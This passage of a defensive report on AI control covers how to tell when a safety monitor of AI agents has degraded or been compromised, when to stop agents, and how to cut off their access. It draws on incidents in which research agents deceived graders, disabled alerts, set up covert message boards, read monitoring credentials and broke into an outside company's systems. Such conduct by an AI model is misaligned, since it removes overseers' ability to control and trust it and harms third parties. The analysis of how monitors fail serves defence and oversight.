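Suppose a degraded monitor catches 95% of the seeded cases it recognises as tests, but only 70% of other seeded cases and of real harmful actions. If it recognises 80% of the seeded cases, it will catch 90% of them, and the score will fall as it would for a nearly healthy monitor, even though the monitor misses 30% of real harmful actions. The score rises only if the monitor recognises fewer than about 62% of the seeded cases. This gap between tests and real actions can arise without any intent to deceive, since a model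 may judge more strictly when a transcript looks artificial. Griffin and colleagues found that some of their test transcripts contained traces of how they had been made, and that these traces affected the monitor's judgement. For example, an agent might reason about a "side task" that was missing from the instructions shown to the monitor.

Staff can make tests harder to recognise by starting from real misconduct and changing as little as possible. AISI checked one of its monitors against examples of cheating that its staff had found by hand, and still treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Staff also need to keep the list of seeded cases where neither the agents nor the monitor can read it.

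Another way to avoid the problem is to set a tripwire, which is something no legitimate task requires, such as a fake customer table, with its own alarm. If a real agent opens the table, staff can check how the monitor rated that session, and the transcript will contain nothing artificial for the monitor to detect. Agents may rarely touch a tripwire, though, so it can't replace regular seeded tests. OpenAI is adding tripwires to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly test its controls.

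### A second monitor of different origin

Operators can also run a second monitor on the same transcripts and examine where the two disagree. The second monitor should run on different machines and come from a different developer, since another copy of the same model would probably misjudge the same transcripts. Hugging Face had such a model available in July, when it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai (one whose weights anyone can download), on its own machines to analyse the attack. It chose GLM-5.2 because the commercial models it tried first had blocked the work, but this also meant that the analysis did not depend on an outside company's systems.

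Disagreements between two monitors on real traffic are hard to interpret because harmful actions are rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 actions are harmful, and the second monitor catches 95% of harmful actions independently of the first. It will catch two or three that the first missed if the first is working normally, and about 14 if the first has degraded to catching 70%. But if the second monitor also wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it will produce about 500 false alarms. That number varies by 20 or so from chance alone, which is enough to hide the extra dozen harmful actions.

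If the operators count only the disagreements that the second monitor rates as severe, and this cuts its false alarms to five, the count rises from about seven to about 19, which is enough for them to notice. A person still has to read the transcripts to decide which monitor was wrong.

The assumption that monitors fail independently is also optimistic. Griffin and colleagues developed all their test cases against other monitors before trying them on the OpenAI monitor, which still missed up to 23% of them. Different monitors evidently share some weaknesses. They also share their inputs. If the transcript omits the copied table, both monitors will rate the session harmless, and their agreement will add no evidence that it was.

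### Network and identity records

Operators can detect false inputs by comparing transcripts with records that other software writes. Network records show which machines exchanged data, when, and how much. Identity records show which credentials were used and what they gave access to. If the invoice agent's transcript describes searching the customer table where it is stored, but the network records show the whole table moving to a second machine, the transcript is wrong.

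These records can also reveal a problem before anyone doubts the monitor. In July 2026, neither company learned of the trouble from a monitor reading agents' transcripts.

| Date | Company | What raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones |
| 4–5 July | OpenAI | Heavy agent activity made a shared software service unavailable, and a monitoring alert followed |
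| Week of 16 July | Hugging Face | AI-assisted sorting of security records linked several signals |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A security tool detected unusual requests related to identities and permissions |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a language model with helping to detect the attack by sorting security records to separate real signals from daily noise. The model worked from records of what had happened on Hugging Face's own machines. At OpenAI, reasoning monitors had mainly covered internal coding and not research tests. The July incident therefore shows that security tools can work where no reasoning monitor is running, but not that they are better at detection than such monitors.

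OpenAI's security tools were also slow to reveal the most serious activity. None of the alerts that OpenAI has described came between 8 and 13 July, when agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI. Security tools are best at recognising unusual behaviour on the systems they cover, so they can miss serious harm that an agent does elsewhere through a connection that looks ordinary. The tools are also vulnerable to interference, since the agents had obtained some credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

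Government testers had a similar experience that month. AISI declared a security incident after an alert led its staff to an agent that had submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. Staff then searched all 122 runs of the evaluation, using automated transcript scans and expert reading, and found 19 cases of concern across 10 runs.

Searching transcripts without such records is less reliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had gained access to outsiders' systems during tests. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, about 141,000, and identified three incidents. The agent had missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.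 Staff noticed this set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for simple traces of an internet connection, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, partly because the first stage did not depend on a model's judgement of which transcripts mattered. But the search still relied on what the transcripts contained, and a separate record of connections leaving the test machines would have shown more directly which tests had reached the internet.

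### OpenAI's claim about its current monitor

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If that is right, developers could expect such monitors to warn them much earlier than the security tools that raised the alarm.

The timing is plausible, since agents reached the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and Hugging Face's systems first disclosed secrets to them early on 11 July, a little over three days later. The agents also left plenty of evidence. OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automated graders, and one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's separate system for reviewing commands would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

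But this is a retrospective result from the developer itself, and OpenAI had already tuned its monitoring techniques on the incident. If the current monitor includes those improvements, as seems likely, it may still catch new incidents, but this result isn't good evidence that it would. METR's search of the July transcripts suggests that a model can miss a lot even with hindsight, since the search overlooked the agent that had started the main message board.

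The claim also doesn't include a false-alarm rate. A monitor that paged staff about one in ten tests would have paged them about this one too, and they might well have dismissed the alert. Even a page might not have stopped the attack, because OpenAI's responders had investigated two alerts by 5 July and the tests still resumed.

Later models may also give such a monitor less to read. According to 凤凰网's report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without any written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for earlier models. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor, and that Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than that of earlier models. However, its agents still reasoned openly when they tried to alter their own records or weaken monitoring, and METR found no evidence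 that agents had successfully tampered with their reasoning.

The claim therefore reasonably supports using reasoning monitors on research tests, but it is weak evidence of how early they would detect the next incident. A fairer trial would freeze the monitor's model and instructions in advance, run the monitor on incidents its developers had not studied, and count how often it paged staff about ordinary work in the same period.

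### Integrity checks and the Ivanti case

An integrity check compares the monitor's files with fingerprints that staff took when they trusted it. If the fingerprint of the weights or instructions has changed, that is strong evidence of interference unless somebody can account for the change. A matching fingerprint is much weaker evidence that the monitor is sound, because the inputs may be false, the original files may have been flawed, or alerts may not be arriving. In October, an agent removed a program's connection to OpenAI's monitor, and the monitor's files could all still have matched.

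The result also depends on what performs the check. The software company Ivanti sells gateways that let an organisation's staff connect to its network from outside. Attackers were exploiting flaws in these gateways by early December 2023. Customers could look for altered files with Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool, part of which ran on the gateway. TechTarget reported that attackers manipulated this internal checker and that Ivanti released an external version in January 2024.

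The external version also failed. On 29 February 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies from four other countries published *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*. It reports that investigators found attackers' tools on gateways where both checkers had found no mismatched files. Some attackers had also returned the gateway to an apparently clean state. CISA warned that the checks could create a false sense of security.

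CISA then experimented on a virtual gateway in an isolated laboratory. Its researchers kept full control of the gateway through factory resets and upgrades, while the checker showed a clean installation. Their foothold was in an encrypted part of the disk. To find it, an administrator would have had to decrypt the disk and compare it with a clean installation, which CISA considered hard to do at the time. CISA advised customers to assume that a sophisticated attacker might remain hidden on a gateway after a reset, and to consider whether to keep using the gateways.

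Ivanti disputed part of this, saying that the laboratory technique did not work in live environments and that nobody had observed an attacker surviving a reset in practice. It may be right, since CISA's evidence on resets came from the laboratory. But CISA found the checkers' failures during real investigations, and Ivanti's reply does not remove that problem. Ivanti also released a new external checker that gives customers unencrypted snapshots of the gateway's files so they can look for changes themselves. This was sensible because it moved part of the inspection off the suspect device.

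A device that may be compromised cannot be relied on to check itself. CISA's advisory warns buyers of such products that if software can modify the tool that validates it, they can establish trust in the device only by returning it to the manufacturer. Likewise, if a monitor's own server calculates the fingerprint of the monitor's weights, an intruder who controls the server can return the expected fingerprint. Staff should instead copy the disk, read the copy on a machine that agents have never been able to reach, and compare its fingerprints with those kept in separate storage. Even this misses changes that exist only in the running program's memory, which is one reason replacing a monitor is often safer than inspecting it.

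### Unexplained silence

If a monitor that normally raises alerts stops raising them, it may have been cut off. The higher its usual alert rate, the more suspicious the silence. If alerts arrive independently at an average of three a day, a day without any will happen by chance about once in 20 days. At 12 a day, it will happen about once in 160,000 days. Real alerts come in clusters and are less frequent at weekends, so operators should compare a quiet Sunday with other Sundays before they rely on these figures.

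A partial drop in flags is harder to interpret, particularly after a change of model. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that switched from Sol to Astra would therefore expect flags to fall by about half, but they would also fall by half if the agents behaved no better and the monitor had started to miss half of their misconduct. Seeded tests can help distinguish between these two explanations, because the number of seeded cases does not depend on how well the agents behave.

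Many operators have systems send a regular signal to show they are running. This reveals a monitor that has crashed, but a monitor can keep sending the signal after somebody disables its alerts, as an agent did at OpenAI on 3 October. Planting a test case that should page the person on call checks more of the steps from detection to alert. If the page doesn't arrive within a set time, the operators know something is broken, but not yet where.

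A missing alert from the monitor is most informative when another system has raised an alarm. Suppose a security tool detects an agent scanning the network, but the monitor sent no alert about that session. The operators then know of a real action that the monitor should have flagged, and they can trace it through the monitoring layer. If the monitor's transcript omits the scan, its input was false. If the transcript includes the scan but the monitor rated it harmless, the monitor's judgement was at fault, whether through tampering or ordinary error. If the monitor rated it severe, the alert was lost. In each case, the operators should also check the identity records for logins to the monitor's own systems, since such access would put the other findings in doubt.

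## Deciding whether to stop the agents, and who decides

Tracing a missing alert through the monitoring layer can take hours, and the agents keep working in the meantime. So someone has to decide whether to stop them without yet knowing what is wrong.

### When a stop is worth its cost

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) mentions two formal ways to decide when to escalate a problem. One is optimal stopping, the mathematics of when to quit gathering evidence and act. The other is a comparison of costs, which is simpler and needs only four numbers:

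- *p*, the chance that the compromise is real
- *L*, the loss if it is real and nobody stops the agents
- *r*, the share of that loss that stopping now would prevent
- *C*, the cost of stopping

If the agents keep running, the developer loses *p* × *L* on average. If the developer stops them, it loses *C* for certain, plus an average of *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* from damage that the stop comes too late to prevent. The developer loses less on average by stopping the agents when *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*.

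Suppose a stop costs $200,000, a real compromise would cost $50 million, and stopping now would prevent 40% of that, or $20 million. The developer should then stop the agents if *p*, the probability that the compromise is real, is above 1% ($200,000 divided by $20 million), so staff should let the agents continue only if they are at least 99% sure that the alarm is false.

The value of *r* matters as much as the quality of the alarm. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) makes this point about monitors that restart an agent when its task seems to be failing. In its example, with the alarm's accuracy unchanged, acting on the alarm lowers the success rate by five percentage points if a fresh attempt never succeeds, but raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80% of the time. Likewise, if agents have already done all the harm they will do, *r* is zero, and even a perfect alarm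 gives no reason to stop them.

*r* also depends on whether agents can resist the stop. METR (2026) studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. It concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not keep one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months, so developers shouldn't assume that last year's estimate of *r* still holds.

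### How little anyone knows about *p* and *L*

Most alarms do not come from agents that mean harm, but *p* is the chance that the monitor has become unreliable, whatever the agent intended. Fortune (2026) reports that when Google DeepMind ran a monitor over about a million coding tasks, most of the flagged events came from agents misreading a request or being too eager to fulfil it. The agent that disabled OpenAI's alerts in October had misapplied an instruction, but the alerts were still off.

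Seeded tests can give a rough value for *p*. In the earlier example, a degraded monitor was six times as likely to miss a case as a healthy one. If the chance of degradation starts at one in 1,000, two misses in a row raise it to about 3.5%, which is above the 1% threshold. A healthy monitor will miss two given cases in a row once in 400 times, so a developer that applied the rule mechanically would stop its agents fairly often. The developer could reasonably argue that most degraded monitors would never lead to a $50 million loss, but it would then need a better estimate of *L*.

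*L* is even harder to estimate, because a few extreme cases can dominate the average. Suppose a compromise would cost $1 million in 19 cases out of 20 and $1 billion in the other. The average is about $50 million, which gives the 1% threshold. A manager who plans for the typical loss of $1 million would not stop the agents until *p* reached 50%. The threshold will also be too high if the developer counts only its own losses, because much of the harm can fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face in July.

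A developer can guard against this with a second condition. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes that an agent relying on stored information may proceed only if the expected loss is low enough and the chance of a loss above a set size is below a limit. In the example above, a *p* of 0.5% is too low to justify a stop on expected loss alone, but it leaves a one in 4,000 chance of losing $1 billion. A developer that had set its limit at one in 10,000 would therefore stop the agents.

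Staff often don't need exact figures. If they agree that *p* is between 3% and 30% and the threshold is 1%, they should stop. When the range includes the threshold, a short investigation may be better than stopping immediately. Suppose half an hour of checking would settle whether the alarm is real. At a *p* of 5%, waiting is better if a real compromise would do less than $3.8 million of extra damage during the delay. At 50%, that limit falls to $200,000. Both limits assume that the check gives a definite answer, which it may not if staff have to rely on the suspect monitor's own records.

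### OpenAI's decisions of 27 June and 19 July

On 27 June 2026, responders at OpenAI traced a security alert to an ExploitGym test. They found that the test's agents were using a shared software service as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. Finding the source may have been reassuring, since a test of hacking skill is supposed to produce suspicious activity. The discovery ruled out an outside attacker, but it also showed that agents had gone outside their task. Agents had held administrator rights over the shared service since the previous evening, but responders did not discover this until 5 July. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

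It is less clear that a stop on 27 June would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the route it knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet by another route. The same repairs after a stop in June might have changed little, so the benefit of a stop depends on what staff learn and fix before they restart.

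The second decision took longer. The events of 19 July, in UTC, were:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A security tool raises an alert |
| 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs |

Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. They first had to connect the alert to ExploitGym, and at the time nothing linked it to the break-in at Hugging Face. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends. OpenAI does not say whether the timing slowed its response, but the timing is a good argument for paging people at any hour.

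The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI describes agents reading these credentials but not using them. But from 14:43 onwards, staff could no longer assume that a lack of alerts from that tool meant nothing was wrong, and the agents kept running for almost three more hours. The delay therefore allowed further damage and cast doubt on one of the sources responders needed to judge how serious the damage was.

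### The 30-minute rule

Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August for its reasoning monitors, the system is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

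A pause is therefore the default. On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because the agents were using the message board. The cost comparison gives a similar result when *L* is large, since a 1% threshold also requires near certainty before the agents may continue.

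If both 30-minute limits had applied on 19 July, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets. This assumes the alert would have counted as severe and staff could have worked out in time which tests to pause. A monitor that reads transcripts only after a session ends adds more delay. Even an hour is too long for some kinds of harm. For example, *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people halt AI agents, includes a scenario in which an agent sells off investments faster than their owner can read the confirmations.

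The rule also depends on people dismissing alerts correctly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept the environments in use for longer than they should have been. Those reviewers had no 30-minute deadline, and an engineer who has one and has just been woken up is likely to make more such mistakes. An engineer who checks the alert against a compromised monitor's records may also dismiss it because of something an agent wrote in them. Staff should be allowed to dismiss a severe alert only if the dismissal is supported by at least one record that the suspect agent could not have written.

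### Who may stop and who may continue

Someone with the authority to stop the agents may not use it. Pilots are required to break off a landing and try again if their approach is unstable, yet *The Law of Stop* reports that they do so in only about 3% of cases. A person on call at an AI developer faces similar pressure to carry on, because a stop disrupts work immediately and colleagues will notice it, while the harm it is meant to prevent may never happen.

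OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its plan also covers who may isolate systems and who coordinates notices to affected outsiders, and it lists unauthorised coordination between agents as a behaviour that may trigger escalation. Escalation would have helped on 5 July, when the leaders handling the incident did not know about a message board that responders had known about on 27 June.

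Stopping the agents should probably be easier than overriding an alert. The person on call should be able to stop them without first finding a manager. Overriding a severe alert should require a second person from outside the affected team, because a research director with a deadline has an incentive to believe the alarm is false. This makes unnecessary stops more likely, but a developer can usually tolerate many of them for each serious compromise that a stop cuts short.

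### Other developers' rules

Anthropic stops first and investigates afterwards, at least in its riskiest tests. Since the summer's incidents it has run a classifier, a model that sorts actions into categories, to detect agents trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent can't continue while people investigate. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, Anthropic asks them to use monitors that end any run that leaves its permitted scope. Stopping first is practical in these tests because little is lost when one run ends. Most of Anthropic's other internal use of agents has offline monitoring, which can't stop an action in progress.

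Anthropic also acted on incomplete evidence in July. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began reviewing old transcripts on 23 July, found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It confirmed three incidents the next day. In June, OpenAI had let its test continue after tracing an alert to it, but Anthropic had the advantage of OpenAI's disclosure, made two days before it stopped its tests. The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic's stop could prevent only future harm.

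Google DeepMind links its responses to how capable its models are. *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (Axios, 2026) describes a plan that begins with evaluating agents' actions and sending alerts, and later adds the means to limit an agent's access or shut it down in real time. Responders still need a rule for when to use these tools.

Companies have been less willing to commit to larger pauses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their own danger limits. Some had made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Those pledges concern the development of new models, for which *C* is far higher than for a single test. A company that fears losing ground to a rival will also count that loss in *C*.

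### Full, partial and gradual stops

A full stop halts every agent. A partial stop halts one test, model or service, and a gradual stop lets some work finish first. Staff can use the same comparison to choose how much to halt. For example, halting only the suspect test might cost $20,000 and prevent 10% of the $50 million loss, while the full stop costs $200,000 and prevents 40%, as before.

| Choice | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Cheapest on average when *p* is |
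|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | $0 | 0% | below 0.4% |
| Partial stop | $20,000 | 10% | 0.4% to 1.2% |
| Full stop | $200,000 | 40% | above 1.2% |

The full stop is now justified only if *p* is at least 1.2%, instead of 1%, because staff should compare it with the partial stop and not with doing nothing. The partial stop is best only for a narrow range of *p* here, and that range narrows further if other agents share the problem. In July, agents from separate test runs joined the same attack, so halting one run would have prevented little.

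Developers have mostly used partial stops and then widened or narrowed them. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, blocked the test entirely the next day, and by 25 July had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, on the latest models it meant to release. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says OpenAI had committed to a two-week pause. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and then restarted most of them, leaving some paused until staff could review them or install a better classifier.

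Neither company has published how much money this cost. OpenAI mentions "significant cost and delays to frontier research", which suggests that *C* for a long pause is well above the $200,000 in the example. Pausing for a few hours to investigate is a separate decision and costs much less, so staff should not delay it because they are imagining a pause of several weeks.

Some tasks are dangerous to interrupt. Stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's payments to a new system may leave both systems unusable. If the stop would add $2 million of damage, *C* rises to $2.2 million and the threshold rises from 1% to 11%. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a method from safety engineering, lists cases in which a controller corrects an AI agent's behaviour and inadvertently increases the possible loss. Harm may also continue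 after an agent is stopped. In another scenario from *The Law of Stop*, an agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover.

A gradual stop can reduce this danger. Staff give the agents no new tasks, hand critical existing tasks to people or simple programs, and halt the rest immediately. But a suspect agent keeps some of its access for longer, so developers should decide in advance which tasks need a gradual stop and where each can safely pause. They shouldn't rely on the agent for this information during an incident, because it may exaggerate the danger of an interruption in order to finish its task.

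### Automatic stops and the compromised monitor

OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems, but then every false alarm about a severe problem would cause an interruption. *RESCUE* (2026), which studies monitors for robots, calculates the tolerable rate of false alarms by comparing what early stops save with what an unnecessary stop and restart cost. Above that rate, the robot's operator would do better never to intervene. In the running example, one useful stop saves $20 million and each unnecessary one costs $200,000, so a developer could tolerate up to 99 false stops for every real one. The tolerable number is far smaller for agents that run a hospital's systems or handle payments.

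The more troubling objection is that the monitor itself may have failed. If it can halt every agent by itself, so can whoever controls it, and a few disruptive false stops might persuade the developer to switch the mechanism off. A monitor could also cause a stop by accident. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced a service to collect better data on the state of its systems. The service overloaded the software that manages its machines, and an outage began four minutes after the launch, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*.

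A developer can answer much of this objection by stopping the agents only when at least two independent signals go off. Suppose it has a monitor that reads agents' reasoning, a security tool that watches the network, and a set of tripwires. Each raises a false alarm on one day in 100 and misses one real compromise in ten. If any one signal could stop the agents, there would be about 11 false stops a year. Requiring two would reduce that to about one in nine years and still catch about 97% of real compromises, compared with 90% for a single signal.

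The arrangement also limits what a compromised monitor can do. If an agent makes it raise a constant alarm, the agents stop only when one of the other two signals also fires, which would happen by mistake about once in 50 days. If the agent makes it report no problems, both other signals must fire to stop the agents, and the catch rate falls to 81%. If the monitor goes silent, the developer can count the silence as an alarm, so either of the other signals is enough to stop the agents. The catch rate then rises to 99%, but false stops become more frequent until staff repair the monitor.

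These figures depend on the signals failing independently, so the signals' credentials should not all be in one secrets store. The number of signals required can vary with how disruptive the stop would be. One signal is enough to end a single test run, as in Anthropic's arrangement, while a developer might require two before automatically halting every agent. The person on call should still be able to stop all the agents without waiting for any signal.

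## Cutting off the agents' access

Stopping an agent does not cancel the accounts, keys and connections it has acquired. On 19 July, an agent at OpenAI created an administrator account shortly before responders began stopping the test runs. According to OpenAI, the responders did not delete the account until more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. Any agent they had missed could have used the account during that time.

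### The order of containment

Responders who can't do everything at once should cut off access in this order:

1. the outbound network
2. credentials
3. shared services through which agents can reach one another
4. the ability to start new copies of an agent
5. write access to records and backups

Blocking outbound network traffic comes first because the company cannot take back data that has left, and a single block applies to every agent, including those that staff have not identified yet. The block has to cover indirect routes, such as the shared software service that OpenAI's agents used in July. Staff also need to close incoming connections. On 19 July, agents created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to the internet.

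Staff should revoke credentials next, because an agent can use them to spread to systems it has not reached. They should start with the keys and administrator accounts that can create other credentials. If they start with ordinary passwords, agents may create new ones faster than staff can revoke the old ones. Issuing replacements can wait until staff have a clean machine to put them on, because an agent that controls a machine can steal a new password as easily as the old one.

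Closing the shared services stops agents from passing on what they have learned. It comes before the block on new copies because a new copy that can't read the others' notes has to start from scratch. Removing write access to records and backups comes last only if the company already keeps its logs and older backups in storage that agents can't overwrite. If agents could erase the only copy, this step comes first, because staff can't recreate a deleted log.

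A large enough team can do all five steps in parallel. The order matters most when few people are available, such as two engineers on a Sunday morning.

US officials published a similar sequence after the SolarWinds compromise of 2020. Intruders, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in Orion, a product that organisations use to monitor their networks. Orion usually had high privileges on those networks, so the victims' own monitoring tool gave the intruders a way in. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise*, from May 2021, required the worst-affected federal agencies to disconnect the network from the internet, reset the master key behind its logins, remove known footholds, rebuild machines, and change the remaining passwords and secrets, in that order. They had to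 reset the master key twice because the login system also keeps the previous version. CISA expected the process to keep each network offline for three to five days.

The guidance supports starting with the network and the most powerful keys. It doesn't cover message boards or new copies because it deals with human intruders, whereas launching another test creates more copies of an AI agent.

### Why ending one process is not enough

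About ten hours after starting the main message board in July, an agent summarized its work for a newcomer with the same task, which became its successor. If OpenAI's staff had then ended only the first agent, the successor could have continued. METR estimates that the successor sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to it. Ending the successor as well would have removed a busy coordinator, but hundreds of other agents could still have read the notes.

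Something close to this experiment happened by accident when many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. The attack slowed but did not stop. Early on 13 July, agents downloaded private code from Hugging Face, using access the group had gained over the previous two days.

OpenAI's tests also launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. These agents could use whatever earlier agents had posted, including 14 credentials belonging to Hugging Face users. Hugging Face saw an attack that was spread across many short-lived computing environments. In an attack like that, processes end on their own all the time, and the work continues in other processes.

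CISA gave similar advice about human intruders in its alert on SolarWinds, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies, Critical Infrastructure, and Private Sector Organizations*. It warned that once an intruder has administrator credentials, fixing individual accounts or servers will probably not remove the intruder, and victims should treat the whole login system as compromised.

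Closing a single shared channel can fail for the same reason. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the shared software service, but agents had set up a new message board in it by 8 July.

### Mapping what an agent could reach

To decide what to revoke, staff can draw a reach map. It shows each credential an agent holds, the systems that the credential opens, and any further credentials stored on those systems. For the invoice agent, the map might look like this:

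```
Invoice agent
 |
 |-- database login --> customer database --> backup key --> backup store
 |
 |-- package token --> package service --> build token --> build server
```

In two steps, an agent assigned to look into late invoices can reach the build server, which installs the monitor's settings. The agent first uses the two credentials it was issued. With the database login, it gets into the customer database, where someone left a backup key in a table. With the package token, it gets into the service that supplies software to all the company's agents, where it finds a token for the build server. In the second step, it uses the backup key to get into the backup store and the build token to get into the build server.

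Staff would need to revoke:

- the database login and the package token
- the backup key and the build token
- every session that anyone opened with these four credentials, since changing a password often leaves existing sessions running
- every account or token that anyone created with them during the exposure window, unless a person can vouch for it

The map should show what the agent could have reached, whether or not it did, because the records of what it did reach may be false. CISA recommended the same kind of tracing after SolarWinds. It advised agencies to treat credentials found on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system later accessed from those accounts as compromised.

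If 39 other agents use the same package service as the invoice agent, staff also have to add whatever those agents hold to the map, because any of them could have left a credential there for the invoice agent to find. Staff should probably make one map for all the agents that share a message board.

A map of the systems that agents could reach also grows quickly. If every system stores three credentials and each opens a new system, two systems after the first step become six after the second, 18 after the third and 54 after the fourth. Staff can stop tracing when they reach a service that stores secrets or issues logins, and assume that an agent could have taken everything in it. At OpenAI, agents had reached such a service by 19 July at the latest, when they read 956 secrets from one store. Similarly, CISA required any agency that could not confirm that all its credential activity was harmless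 to assume that the intruders held the most powerful credential on its Orion server.

Cutting off the agents' access will usually mean revoking more credentials than necessary. Some will belong to scheduled jobs that nobody remembers, and those jobs will fail. Staff can fix the jobs within days, but one overlooked credential may let the agents back in.

### What a delay costs

The number of actions that agents complete before staff cut them off is the number of agents, times the actions each takes per minute, times the minutes that pass. Forty agents each taking six actions a minute complete 80,160 actions in 334 minutes, the delay between the alert and the first stops on 19 July. In 30 minutes they complete 7,200. If 1% of the actions are irreversible, the agents complete about 802 irreversible actions in 334 minutes and 72 in 30 minutes.

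Irreversible actions include deleting the only copy of a file and sending data outside the company. Reading a secret is also irreversible, even though staff can replace the secret afterward.

The pace assumed in the example is fast. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in an attack that lasted about a weekend, or roughly six a minute across all the agents, compared with 240 a minute in the example. But Hugging Face could record only activity on its own systems, and the average doesn't show bursts.

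The calculation also assumes that the number of agents stays the same. If that number doubled at the end of every hour, the agents would complete 707,520 actions in 334 minutes, almost nine times as many. The order of containment therefore includes a block on new copies, even though starting a copy does no harm by itself.

Developers can reduce the damage in advance with controls that work before anyone decides to stop the agents:

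| Control | Irreversible actions in 334 minutes | In 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 802 | 72 |
| Each agent limited to one action a minute | about 134 | 12 |
| Each agent limited to one irreversible action in any 60 minutes | at most 240 | at most 40 |
| Credentials expire after an hour unless the monitor passes its tests | about 144 | 72 |
| One person approves each irreversible action, taking five minutes | at most 66 | at most 6 |

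A limit on all actions reduces the damage to a sixth, but it slows legitimate work just as much. The reduction also assumes that the share of irreversible actions stays at 1%, but an agent could choose the most harmful actions within its limit. Limiting only irreversible actions caps their number whatever the agent intends. Normal work in this example involves 3.6 irreversible actions per agent per hour, so even this limit would interfere with it. A company might keep a looser limit on ordinary days and tighten it when an alarm sounds.

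Short-lived credentials help during the delay if renewal depends on the monitor passing its seeded tests, but not if a system renews them automatically. The figure of 144 assumes that the tests reveal the failure immediately, which is optimistic because a partly degraded monitor can pass many tests before anyone notices.

Expiry is more dependable as protection against what responders overlook. Suppose they stop 36 of the 40 agents and miss four. If the four agents' credentials expire an hour later, the agents will have completed 1,440 more actions, about 14 of them irreversible. If the credentials don't expire and nobody notices for a day, the total will be 34,560, with about 346 irreversible. In July, agents obtained year-long access tokens from OpenAI's shared service, but CISA notes that one common type of login token lasts an hour in most organisations, and that even 24 hours could be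 unusual. Expiry doesn't protect against an agent that has taken the key used to issue new tokens, which is another reason to replace such keys first.

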